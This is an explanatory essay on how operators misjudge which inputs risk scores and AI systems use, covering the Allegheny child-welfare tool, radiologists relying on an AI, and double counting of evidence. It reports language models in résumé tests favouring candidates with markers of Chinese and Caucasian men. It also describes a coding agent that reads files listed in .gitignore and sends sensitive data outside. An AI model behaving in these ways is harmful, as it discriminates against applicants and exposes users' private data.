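# Operators' False Beliefs About Which Inputs an AI System Uses

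## What it means to be wrong about a system's inputs

Many organisations use a computer system to produce a score or recommendation, which a person then accepts, adjusts or overrides. That person, the operator, may be a judge, clinician, loan officer, recruiter or hotline worker. The system's inputs are the data it receives. Operators usually have some idea of which inputs affect its output, but that idea is often wrong.

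Call screeners on a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, recommend which reports the county should investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes observations of screeners using the tool. One of them, C7, said that the allegations in a report have no impact on the score. C7 then reran the tool on a case that had an old allegation of truancy and new ones of neglect and caregiver substance abuse, and the score went up.

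C7's belief was once correct. The tool's first version ignored allegations, according to *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the methodology report on the second version. In November 2018 the county replaced that version with one that takes them into account. Kawakami and colleagues give the staff's experience only as group totals, so it is unknown whether C7 learned the job under the old version.

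### How inputs become an output

A risk score turns a probability into something an operator can read at a glance. The second version of the Allegheny tool estimates the probability that a court will order a child's removal from home within two years. (The county's current web page, Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of "harm", which is a wider thing.) To build the model, the developers took 32,224 past records, each pairing one child with one investigated report, and looked at which children the courts had later removed. They had 451 variables for every record. A method called LASSO searched for weights that predicted removals well, while pushing a weight to zero wherever its variable added little. That left 126 variables with a weight. For each child on a new report the tool computes a sum:

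s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₂₆x₁₂₆

Each x is the value of one input, each b is that input's weight, and b₀ is a fixed starting value. Many inputs are yes-or-no facts. If the report alleges neglect of the child, the matching x is 1 and the tool adds that input's weight to the sum; if not, x is 0 and the tool adds nothing. The sign of b determines whether the input raises or lowers the sum, and its size determines by how much. The tool then scores the child by rank against others, with a score of 20 meaning the top 5 percent of predicted risk. The screener sees only the highest score among the children on the report or, for the riskiest and some of the least risky reports, a message instead of the number.

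A language model has no such list of columns. Its input is text: the prompt, any documents the operator or software attaches, and results from tools such as web search. The mix changes from one request to the next, and a sentence that decides one answer may make no difference to another. The operator may never have seen most of this text. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, point out that newer systems act across a user's files, applications and the web. In their example, a programmer believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in .gitignore, a list that tells version-control software what to skip. The agent can read them, and the programmer unintentionally sends sensitive data to an outside company. Operators may have to work with both sorts of system in one job. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Introducing the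 Allegheny County Street Stabilization Team* (2026) describes a programme in which a predictive model produces referrals and language models help staff think through the cases.

### Five kinds of error

A person's mental model of a system is the set of beliefs they use to explain and predict its behavior. This model can be wrong about the system's inputs in five ways.

- The operator believes in an input that the system does not use. Someone who thinks that the Allegheny score contains an entry for race makes this mistake, because none of the 126 weighted variables records race.
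- The operator misses an input that the system does use. C7 missed the allegations. A harder one to guess is the time of day: one weighted variable records whether the report came in during the morning.
- The operator misjudges the weight, for instance by assuming that a family's past referrals settle the score when they account for a few variables among 126.
- The operator gets the direction wrong. A screener might expect every extra child on a report to raise the score, whereas Kawakami and colleagues report that the number of children carries a negative weight.
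- The operator holds a belief that an update has made obsolete. The tool's first version drew on public benefit records, such as food assistance, and the second does not.

An obsolete belief is also always wrong in one of the other four ways, but it deserves separate treatment because its cause is different. The operator may have understood the system correctly before it changed, and better initial training would not have helped.

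### Data received, data used and data inferred

A system uses an input if changing that input would change the output. A system can receive many inputs that it does not use. For example, only 126 of the 451 available variables are weighted. A screener who knows that a record is in the county's data warehouse therefore knows very little about whether the system uses it.

A system may also use proxies, which are inputs that carry information about something else, as a postcode may about income. The second version of the Allegheny tool dropped benefit records, but its weighted variables include the poverty rate and whether Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the child's birth. The Medicaid variable comes from birth records, which the first version did not use. A screener would therefore be right to say that the score no longer uses benefit records, but wrong to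 conclude that it takes no account of poverty.

A system may also be able to infer something without using it. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested how 18 language models screen job applicants. They took 100 résumés without names and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that Singaporeans would associate with one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders. The models shifted their hiring choices in favour of the markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, and those asked to name the candidate's ethnicity did so almost perfectly. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, ran a similar test with nine models and 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney. These models recovered the intended background about 76 percent of the time, yet any common difference in suitability scores between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points out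 of 100. This is weak evidence that the models didn't use the background, because most of them shortlisted everybody and the scores bunched together. Still, nobody can tell what a model will act on just from what it can infer.

### How researchers score a belief

To score a belief, a researcher gets the operator to state it and then compares it with the truth. Sanchez and colleagues list the usual ways to elicit beliefs, including interviews, thinking aloud while working, comprehension scales, prediction tests and card sorting. They warn that results from different methods are hard to compare because each method is based on a different assumption about what a mental model is.

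The choice of question affects which of the five errors a study can detect. An open question ("What goes into this score?") doesn't suggest answers, but people leave out things they know. A checklist catches those omissions but encourages guessing, so a fair one has to include some inputs that the system does not use. Asking operators to rank the inputs tests their beliefs about weight, and asking whether an input raises or lowers the score tests their beliefs about direction.

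Prediction tests have people perform a task instead of stating an opinion. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In forward simulation, a person looks at a case and estimates the system's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person changes one attribute to get a different output, which comes closer to measuring a belief about a particular input. Prediction tests also work for language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used 50 items, with seven altered versions of each question, to test whether people could predict the model's new answers.

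People can predict an algorithm's behavior well without a correct mental model of it. Popowski and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned*, found that accuracy rose with the match between a participant's mental model and the algorithm's design, but that many participants predicted well with a partial match or none. For example, if families with many past referrals also tend to have many past case openings, a screener who is mistaken about which of the two the algorithm uses will still predict correctly most of the time, and will err only on the unusual family with many of one and few of the other. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) accordingly treats prediction as one of several abilities that make up understanding, although its main measure was the share of 20 decisions that a participant predicted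 correctly.

### Where the truth comes from

Judging whether an operator is wrong requires knowing which inputs the system actually uses, and that knowledge is less certain than it seems. Researchers can get it from documentation, from the model's coefficients (its weights), or from tests that alter or remove an input.

Documentation is often incomplete. The 126 Allegheny variables are public, but the county gives out their weights only on request, so an outsider can check whether the tool uses an input but not how much it counts or in which direction. Documentation also goes out of date. Kawakami and colleagues report a small positive weight for substance abuse and a small negative one for neurotic disorders. The April 2019 list contains neither, only broad indicators of whether a person has any behavioural health history. It also lacks the counts of children aged 3 to 18 that supposedly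 carry negative weights. The developers planned to bring more detailed health fields back, so a later revision may explain part of the mismatch. Or the comparison may mix two versions of the tool, in which case the researchers judged some screeners' beliefs against an outdated list of inputs. Any input disclosure, meaning an attempt to tell operators which inputs a system uses or lacks, would have the same gaps.

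Coefficients are better evidence, at least for a model that is a simple sum, but they are hard to interpret when inputs are correlated. The Allegheny list counts a child's referrals over the past 90 days, the past 365 and the past 548. One extra referral a month ago adds 1 to all three counts, which changes the model's sum by b₉₀ + b₃₆₅ + b₅₄₈. One of those coefficients could be negative while their total is positive. A screener who says "more referrals, higher score" is describing the total, so a researcher who checks the claim against a single coefficient may mark a correct belief as an error. LASSO also tends to keep only one of two variables that carry nearly the same information, and the choice sometimes depends on chance in the training data. A language model has no coefficient for any single document or sentence, so this kind of evidence isn't available for it.

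The remaining way to find out whether a tool uses an input is to test it. Some Allegheny screeners do this informally by running the tool with one relative left out of a report, then running it again with the relative included. If the output is otherwise stable, a change shows that the input affects the score. No change is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the displayed score moves only when the sum crosses into another 5 percent band and the change affects the highest score on the report. The output may also be unstable. One supervisor saw a 14 turn into a 7 on a rerun with no apparent change in the inputs. C7's single rerun would be weak evidence without the methodology report to support it.

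Tests that remove an input can understate its importance when it is correlated with another input, a well-known weakness. In the standard procedure, leave-one-covariate-out, an analyst drops one input, refits the model without it and measures how much worse the predictions get. *iLOCO* (2025) explains that when two important inputs are strongly correlated, each can stand in for the other, so both appear to have almost no importance until the analyst removes them together. In simulations in *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025), the procedure picked out the input that mattered at a correlation of 0.2, but that input's measured importance shrank at 0.8. Other measures can overstate an input's importance. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) gives an example with a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, in which unevenly correlated inputs led a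 common measure to rank pure noise above the real signals. Refitting also means that the procedure tests whether a new model would need the input, which differs from whether the model in use relies on it.

The résumé studies had a similar problem, though they involved no refitting. Tan and colleagues removed hobbies, then volunteering, then activities, and finally languages. One model's success in identifying ethnicity stayed near 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1 until languages were removed, then dropped to 0.13. Because the other three were already gone, the drop doesn't show that the model had relied on languages alone. Chen and Xiao noticed this, gave every candidate the same language line, and found that the models could still identify ethnicity from prose about community work and interests.

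Two further sources, feature attribution and self-reports, cannot serve as ground truth because they must themselves be tested for faithfulness. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it identifies what actually changed the output. Feature attribution methods assign each input a share of the credit for one output. A self-report is a language model's own statement of what influenced its answer.

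### What oversight asks of operators

Rules on human oversight call for operators to catch the system's errors, supply context it lacks and notice when a decision rests on unlawful grounds. To do any of this, operators need to know which inputs the system uses. A mistake in a father's jail record affects the score only if the system uses jail records. Context is useful when it is private information, meaning that it bears on the outcome and the operator has it but the system does not use it. An operator who does not know what the system uses cannot tell which facts are private, and may double count a fact by adjusting the score for something already in it. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the Allegheny score was meant to summarise administrative records for cases in which the call itself gave incomplete information. That division of labour was fairly clear until the tool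 began using allegations, and has been less clear since. An operator who has checked that race is not an input still needs to consider whether other inputs act as proxies for it.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined the role that 41 laws, guidance documents and other policy texts give to people who oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, following the European Union's data protection law. Fourteen stress human discretion, including Allegheny County's assurance that supervisors "have full discretion". Only seven call for "meaningful" human input. These suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it reaches its decisions and weigh all the relevant information, though none defines "meaningful" precisely.

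Green concludes that the policies assume an ability that people lack, according to most of the evidence. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were, and judges in several US jurisdictions have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. Green notes an exception in Allegheny County, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The 41 documents are not a representative sample, since ten concern risk assessment tools that Green chose partly because they were controversial. More importantly for the question of inputs, most of this evidence measures how well people override algorithms, not what they believed about them. A judge could know every input to a risk score and still override it badly, out of caution or prejudice.

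## How a wrong belief about inputs leads to a wrong decision

A false belief about a score's inputs can mislead even an operator who is neither overcautious nor prejudiced. The operator then corrects a score that was already right, or accepts one that needed correcting. The size of the error depends on the input's weight and on how unusual the case is.

### Leaving an input out or counting it twice

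Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, study people who adjust an algorithm's forecasts. Their model divides the inputs that bear on an outcome into public ones, which the algorithm has, and private ones, which only the person has:

outcome = f(public inputs, private inputs) + noise

Here f is the true relationship between the inputs and the outcome, and the noise is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted. The algorithm uses only the public inputs, so however well its developers fit it, its forecast will be off when the private inputs are unusual. A person who has those inputs can then forecast better.

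Their numerical example has one public input, A, and one private input, B. The expected outcome, which can be read as the demand for a product, is

Y = 131 + 1.6A + 0.75B

The algorithm uses only A, so its forecast is 131 + 1.6A. For a product with A = 50 and B = 100, the forecast is 211. The expected outcome is 286, because B contributes another 75. An operator who knows that the algorithm doesn't use B can add the 75, but one who believes that it already includes B has no reason to adjust the forecast and ends up 75 too low.

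Now take a product with A = 80 and B = 0. The forecast and the expected outcome are both 259, so the operator should not change the forecast. But suppose the operator thinks the algorithm left out A and assumed a typical value of 50. This product's A is 30 higher than that, so the operator adds 1.6 × 30 = 48, counting A twice, and gets 307.

Both of these operators know exactly how A and B affect demand and are mistaken only about the algorithm. The same arithmetic works for mistakes about weight and direction, again assuming the operator takes 50 as the typical value of A.

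| Product | What the operator believes about the algorithm | Adjustment | Final forecast | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 50, B = 100 | It already includes B | none | 211 | 286 |
| A = 80, B = 0 | It leaves out A | +48 | 307 | 259 |
| A = 80, B = 0 | It adds 1.0 per unit of A, not 1.6 | +18 | 277 | 259 |
| A = 80, B = 0 | It subtracts 1.6 per unit of A | +96 | 355 | 259 |

When an operator leaves out an input or counts it twice, the error is the input's weight times the difference between its actual value and the value that the operator or the algorithm assumed. If A were 51 instead of 80, the operator who double counts it would be off by only 1.6. An operator could therefore do well on ordinary cases for years and never have a reason to give up a false belief.

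Knowing the correct list of inputs does not always prevent double counting either. Suppose that B tends to be high when A is high, and averages 0.4 × A. If developers fit an algorithm to past products using only A, its weight will be 1.9 instead of 1.6, because each extra unit of A comes with an average of 0.4 units of B, and each unit of B adds 0.75. For a product with A = 50 and B = 20, the forecast is then 226, which is exactly right. An operator who correctly believes that B is not an input, and so adds 0.75 × 20 = 15, makes the forecast 15 too high. A already acts as a proxy for B, so only the part of B that A does not predict is private information. An Allegheny screener could make this mistake by raising a family's score for poverty because the tool no longer uses benefit records, even though other inputs still reflect poverty.

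### Giving the algorithm the same weight every time

Operators may not reason about inputs at all. Balakrishnan and colleagues hypothesise that people tend to average their own estimate with the algorithm's, and to use the same weights in every case:

final = λ × algorithm + (1 − λ) × own estimate

The weight λ ranges from 0, for a person who always ignores the algorithm, to 1, for a person who always copies it.

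If an operator's own estimates are 20 too high, the operator estimates 306 for the product with A = 50 and B = 100. With λ = 0.5, averaging this with the algorithm's 211 gives 258.5, which is 27.5 too low. The operator's own estimate was closer, so the algorithm got too much weight. For the product with A = 80 and B = 0, the operator estimates 279, and averaging this with the algorithm's 259 gives 269, which is 10 too high. The algorithm's estimate was exactly right, so it got too little weight.

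Changing λ improves one forecast but worsens the other. With λ = 0.2, the forecast for the product with the high B becomes 287, which is nearly perfect, but the forecast for the other product rises to 275. No constant λ can be right for both, because the algorithm lacks important information about only one of them. Adding 0.75 × B to the algorithm's forecast gives the right answer each time, but the operator can only do that if they know that B is the input the algorithm lacks.

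In their Study 1, Balakrishnan and colleagues asked online participants to predict demand for 20 products while showing them an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight across products. When private information mattered for only some of the products, this raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent, because they adjusted the algorithm's predictions too little when their private information was valuable and too much when it was not.

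A person who uses a constant weight might have a false belief about the algorithm's inputs, have no belief about them, or know exactly what they are and average out of habit. The researchers did not ask participants which inputs they thought the algorithm used, so Study 1 cannot separate these possibilities. Two other experiments provide some indirect evidence that knowledge of the inputs matters. Balakrishnan and colleagues cut prediction error by 25 percent in the second experiment by making the algorithm's inputs transparent, and by 34 percent in the third by steering people to deviate only on private information. If habit explained everything, disclosing the inputs should have made little difference, although the disclosure may also have prompted people to think harder about when to deviate.

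### Double counting evidence

Judges and clinicians often work with probabilities, and evidence multiplies the odds. Suppose a clinician thinks a patient is as likely as not to have a disease, which means odds of 1 to 1. If an X-ray then shows a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it, the odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent.

Suppose an AI system has already taken the shadow into account and its output is 80 percent. A radiologist notices the same shadow, treats it as fresh evidence, and multiplies the odds by four again. The odds become 16 to 1, or 94 percent, although the radiologist has added no new information.

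If the radiologist instead has evidence that the AI lacks, such as a persistent cough that is also worth 4 to 1, the right answer is 94 percent, provided the cough and the shadow are independent signs. A radiologist who thinks the AI has already counted the cough will stay at 80 percent, which is too low. The radiologist needs to know which inputs the AI used in order to choose between the two numbers.

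Real cases usually fall in between, because two readings of an X-ray overlap only partly. If each reading is worth 4 to 1 and half of each one's contribution is shared (measured in logarithms of the odds), the correct total is 8 to 1, or 89 percent. Economists call failing to account for this overlap "correlation neglect". *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) builds a general theory around correlation neglect, in which the benefit of AI assistance depends partly on how much the AI adds to what the person already knows.

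An error in a probability matters when it moves the operator's estimate across the threshold for acting. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) estimated this threshold for radiologists by comparing the probabilities they reported with the follow-ups they recommended. At the median, a false alarm counted as half as bad as a missed condition, which implies recommending a follow-up when the probability is above one in three. Moving from 80 to 94 percent therefore does not change the decision. But if a patient's odds of having the condition start at 1 to 10, evidence that multiplies those odds by four brings the probability to 29 percent, which does not justify a follow-up. A radiologist who counts that evidence twice gets 62 percent and recommends one.

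### What radiologists did with an AI's probabilities

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to study how professionals combine their own reading with an AI's. Most were recruited through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers. The radiologists examined chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. For each patient, they used a slider to report the probability of various conditions and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

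The researchers varied whether radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). Radiologists saw the X-ray in all four resulting conditions. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It does not use clinical history, so the history is private information for the radiologist.

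The experiment had three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists assessed different patients in each condition. In the second, 33 radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. In the third, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The second and third designs are important for studying double counting because they show how a radiologist's opinion of the same patient changes when the AI's probability is added.

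Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers had five chest specialists at Mount Sinai read every case. A condition counted as present if the specialists' average estimate of its probability was above 50 percent, so accuracy in this experiment means agreement with those five specialists. The results held up when the researchers set the standard in several other ways, including one that kept only the cases on which the specialists were clear.

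The AI did better than 78 percent of the radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it gave the higher probability to the patient with the condition 85 percent of the time. A formula that combined the radiologist's opinion with the AI's did so 88 percent of the time, so using both could improve accuracy. Seeing the AI's probabilities brought the radiologists' own probabilities 18.3 percent closer to the AI's, but did not significantly improve their average accuracy. Clinical history, however, reduced their average distance from the specialists' verdict by 4.0 percent.

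The average stayed flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a probability close to zero and less accurate when it gave one in the middle of the range. They also did worse with the AI on cases where, without it, they had been confident that a condition was absent. Some of that last effect may have occurred even without the AI, since a person who gives an extreme answer once tends to give a milder one the next time. This tendency doesn't explain the loss at the AI's mid-range probabilities, because those cases are grouped by the AI's output, which is fixed for each X-ray.

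### How the researchers inferred double counting

A person who combines information correctly can't expect to do worse by getting more of it, since the worst that useless information deserves is to be ignored. The losses therefore show that the radiologists made some mistake in combining the AI's probability with their own. To work out which, Agarwal and colleagues used a model that an economist, David Grether, introduced in 1980. In simplified form:

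log-odds with the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds without the AI

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition. The weights b and d are both 1 for someone who combines the two sources perfectly. If b is smaller than d, the person gives the AI too little weight relative to their own opinion. The researchers call this automation neglect.

Automation neglect alone cannot explain the losses. A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight, but gives their own opinion the correct weight, still adjusts their assessment in the right direction, only not far enough. Whenever the AI changes such a radiologist's decision, the new decision is the correct one given all the information.

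The other possible mistake concerns the term for the AI's evidence. Its correct value depends on what the radiologist has already seen, because the AI and the radiologist studied the same X-ray. Their errors are correlated. Among patients whom the specialists judged not to have a condition, radiologists working without the AI gave higher probabilities to those the AI also rated as more likely to have it. A radiologist who ignores this dependence treats the AI as though it had examined something else. The researchers call this mistake signal dependence neglect, a broad form of double counting.

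This mistake can lead a radiologist to raise a probability estimate that should be lowered. Suppose a condition affects one patient in ten, and the AI gives a patient a 30 percent probability of having it. On its own, that output is evidence for the condition, since it is well above the usual rate. But if the radiologist has already looked at the X-ray and estimated 60 percent, the AI's output is a reason to lower that estimate, because the AI normally gives a high probability too when an X-ray looks that bad. A radiologist who ignores the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own raises the estimate instead. Radiologists in the experiment made a similar error. When the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 percent, they reported higher probabilities on average with the AI than without it, while a correct combination of the two would have lowered them.

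The researchers estimated a correct combination for each case by applying a machine-learning method to the radiologists' unaided probabilities and the AI's. They then compared three versions of the model. The version in which radiologists ignore the overlap fitted far better than the two in which they allow for it, with a misfit statistic of 3.25 against 32.22 and 29.27. Its estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d. On this account, the radiologists made both mistakes, misreading what the AI's output implied and then giving that misreading about a quarter of full weight.

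In 22.5 percent of assessments, ignoring the overlap would push a radiologist the wrong way. In those cases, seeing the AI's output increased radiologists' distance from the specialists' verdict by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average distance across the experiment was 0.22. Automation neglect alone would have reduced the distance by 0.060. The researchers' preferred model predicted an increase of 0.023, about half the observed size.

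This is fairly good evidence that the radiologists failed to allow for overlap, but the conclusion is inferred from how well a model fits. The researchers did not register this part of the analysis in advance, and it assumes that a radiologist's reported probabilities capture everything that the radiologist and the AI both took from the X-ray. They did rule out one alternative explanation, that radiologists fear liability and so report the higher of their own probability and the AI's. Such radiologists would never revise downwards, but these radiologists did when the AI's probability was close to zero.

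### Did the radiologists have a false belief?

The experiment gives little evidence that the radiologists were wrong about the AI's inputs. The instructions stated that the AI used only the chest X-ray. The radiologists saw 50 examples of its output and had to pass a comprehension test before starting. Of the 104 who left comments about the AI at the end, only two seemed confused about it.

The results for clinical history support the same conclusion. A radiologist who thought the AI had already used a patient's history would rely less on that history when the AI's probabilities were on the screen. Agarwal and colleagues found no significant sign of this, although detecting such a difference takes more data than detecting an overall effect.

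The radiologists could still have been wrong about what the AI used within the X-ray. Someone who knows that the AI uses the X-ray might still imagine that it picks up patterns no human eye can find, and it would then make sense to treat it as an independent second opinion. The AI's output was a probability for each condition, which didn't show which parts of the image mattered, as a heatmap might have. Agarwal and colleagues say they take no position on whether the radiologists had a wrong mental model of the AI or had the right one and reasoned badly from it. They did not ask the radiologists what they believed the AI used within the image, so the experiment shows the harm from double counting but can't settle which of these explanations is right.

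### Overconfidence as a rival explanation

Perhaps operators override algorithms simply because they overrate their own judgment. This would lead to bad overrides even among operators who know exactly which inputs the algorithm uses.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports strong evidence of this among amateurs. Online participants judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true, with the help of probabilities from GPT-4o, a language model. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities to be accurate on average, so that about 70 percent of the statements given a 70 percent probability were true, and checked that participants understood this. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 percent were true.

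The researchers used data from a second stage to estimate how participants combined their own information with the AI's. From these estimates, they calculated that perfect reasoning would have raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Removing overconfidence alone would have raised it by 1.7 points, and removing the tendency to underweight the AI alone would have raised it by only 0.1. When the researchers fitted the same kind of model as in the radiology experiment, the weight on the participant's own opinion was 1.6, well above the correct value of 1.

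The radiologists' weight on their own opinion was 0.88, so overconfidence of this sort does not explain their mistakes. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. The fact-checkers' information also barely overlapped with the AI's, unlike the radiologists', and this difference seems at least as important. GPT-4o had no internet access, while participants reported using outside sources for 64 percent of the statements in the first stage. With so little shared evidence, there was almost nothing to double count, so the fact-checking experiment could not have detected the radiologists' mistake.

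Overconfidence also fits poorly with Study 1 of Balakrishnan and colleagues. Overconfident people would always give the algorithm too little weight. The participants gave it too little weight when they had nothing useful to add, but too much when they had something useful to add.

People also tend to discount other people's information, apparently even without a false belief about it. In *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon et al., 2026), 292 adults learned about an urn from balls that they and a partner drew. Participants gave their partner's draws 41 percent less weight than their own, even when they sat beside the partner and watched, so they could hardly have been mistaken about where the information came from. The estimate is not very precise (p = 0.04), and the information came from a person rather than an algorithm. Still, the result means that researchers can't conclude that an operator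 has misunderstood a score's inputs just because the operator gives the score little weight.

To test this convincingly, researchers would need to ask operators which inputs they think the system uses, change that belief for a randomly chosen group, and record how operators adjust the system's output on cases where the belief matters. Neither the radiology experiment nor Study 1 did this. The arithmetic shows that a false belief about inputs is enough to produce large errors, and the experiments show that people make errors of the predicted kind, but neither shows how many of those errors come from false beliefs.

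### Where the beliefs might come from

An operator who has never seen a list of the system's inputs has to guess, and may do so by projection, which means assuming that the system considers whatever the operator would consider. Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) studied projection in members of the public in *The Human Black-Box*, and their results suggest that people project less onto algorithms than onto other people.

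*Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms* (Young, 2022) describes research that started from the idea that people think they understand human decision-makers better than algorithms. In the first experiment, participants read about an expert or an algorithm that assessed a defendant, an MRI scan or a job applicant's video interview. They rated their understanding of the expert more highly in all three settings. Asking people to explain how the decision was made lowered their ratings, especially for the expert. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, by Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, likewise reports that people understand human medical decisions less well than they think.

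Bonezzi and colleagues then tested whether projection was responsible. They told some of 400 participants that ordinary people are good at judging whether a defendant will reoffend, and told the others that ordinary people are very bad at it. If participants use their own reasoning as a guide to someone else's, those who feel more capable should also feel that they understand that person better. Participants who were told that people are good at the task did rate their understanding of a judge higher, at an average of 4.64 against 3.76 on a seven-point scale. For an algorithm, the two groups' ratings were nearly the same, at 3.96 and 3.99. In another experiment, also with 400 people, some participants first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist or an algorithm. This reduced their sense of understanding the radiologist from 4.17 to 3.25, but did not significantly change their sense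 of understanding the algorithm.

Bonezzi and colleagues measured how well people felt they understood a decision, not which inputs they thought it used. Their participants were also online volunteers with no experience of the systems, whereas a call screener sees scores every day. Applying the findings to operators is therefore speculative. But if operators also project less onto algorithms, they may be less likely to assume that a system shares their concerns, and more likely to think of it as a crude calculator that misses things they would notice. The first belief leads operators to neglect private information, as the one who stopped at 211 did, and the second leads them to double count, as the one who went to 307 did.

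Participants also overestimated how well they understood algorithms, even though they projected little of their own thinking onto them. In the experiment about reoffending, they first rated their understanding of the algorithm at about 4 out of 7. They lowered their ratings to a little over 3 after trying to write out its process step by step, putting the word "GAP" wherever they did not know something.

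## What child welfare workers believed about their risk scores

Two field studies recorded what child welfare workers said about risk scores while using them. These workers saw the scores every day, which gave them more to learn from than online volunteers have. In both studies, they were right about some inputs and wrong about others, and they used these beliefs to explain why a score seemed too high or too low.

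### How Allegheny's screeners learned about the tool

Over two visits, Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing staff at the Allegheny hotline. They watched nine call screeners and two supervisors at work, asked them to think aloud, and then interviewed all eleven along with two more supervisors. The screeners took 32 calls and used the tool to make a recommendation on seven of them, and the supervisors made 14 decisions with it.

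The county had been using the tool for about five years, but most of these workers knew little about how it worked. One screener, C3, asked the interviewer which inputs it used. Staff had attended a three-hour training session before the tool launched in 2016. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) describes the session as a brief overview of predictive risk modelling, how the developers built the model and how well it predicted. Few of the workers could remember anyone telling them which inputs the tool used or how much weight each one had, and the tool's screen showed only a number or a message.

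The workers taught themselves about the scores. Screeners would look up a family's records, guess the score and then run the tool. C7 described this as gambling on the result. The screeners worked close together and talked over scores that surprised them, such as a 19 for a family whose allegations seemed minor. They also reran the tool with a person added or left out.

Screeners often guessed the score accurately, but people can predict an algorithm well without knowing its inputs. Screeners can learn more by rerunning the score, though one rerun often changes several inputs. Adding a father to a report can bring in his jail record, his other children's histories and one more parent at once, so the screener can't tell which of these moved the score. C6 said that screeners constantly assume one particular factor must be driving the score.

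### Belief and fact, input by input

Kawakami and colleagues compared what the workers believed with what the tool's documentation said. The table gives the main items.

| Input | What workers believed | What the tool did |
|---|---|---|
| Type of allegation | C1 and S3 knew that it counted; C9, S1 and S2 were unsure or thought it counted for little; C7 said it had no effect | Used it from November 2018 |
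| Welfare benefits | Receiving them raises the score | Stopped using most or all benefit records in November 2018 |
| Number of people on the report | More people means a higher score | Gave positive weights to the numbers of parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, and reportedly a negative weight to the number of children |
| Past referrals | More referrals means a higher score | Gave them a positive weight |
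| Age of the alleged victim | A younger victim means a higher score | Gave more weight to infants, toddlers and preschoolers than to teenagers |
| Criminal history | A record raises the score | Used jail and juvenile probation records |

The mistake about allegations is the clearest. It is also the strangest, because the screeners had asked for this input themselves. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the county first left out the current allegation because a screener could weigh it alongside the tool's estimate of long-term risk. The county later added it because doing so increased staff's confidence in the score. When Kawakami and colleagues visited, several workers still did not know about the change or thought it had made little difference.

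Workers said they overrode the tool mainly because of the allegations. The tool receives only a broad category of allegation, such as "Neglect" or "Parent/Child Conflict", so a screener is right to adjust the score for the caller's other details. But a screener who also adjusts for the category is counting it twice.

The belief about welfare benefits is harder to judge. One supervisor, S1, said that receiving public assistance and having committed a crime drove a family's score. The county says it excluded benefits data from the second version because the incoming data no longer matched the older data used to build the model. If so, S1's belief about benefits was out of date. It was too simple even for the first version, since the county reports that for 45 percent of families, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families got without them.

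However, *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, describes only some of the benefits data as dropped. The auditors had the weights the county was using in July 2021, and they discuss variables that record whether a family member was ever eligible for benefits. If they are right, S1 was only partly wrong. Some of the disagreement may be about labels, such as whether the Medicaid variable counts as benefits data.

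The negative weight for children is also doubtful, because it is one of several weights reported by Kawakami and colleagues that do not match the county's 2019 list of variables. The ACLU audit adds to the doubt because it found that only three behavioural health variables had any weight in the 2021 model, and none was one of the specific diagnoses that Kawakami and colleagues mention.

Even if the negative weight was real, a screener who misunderstood it could still be right about the displayed score, which is the highest of any child on the report. The ACLU gives the example of a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18. The alleged victim is the five-year-old, but the 18 makes the whole family "high risk". Without the 15-year-old on the report, the highest score would have been about 10. A negative weight might lower each child's own score a little as the family grows,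 but adding a sibling with a high score would still raise the displayed score. C5, who said that more people meant a higher score, may have been describing this effect.

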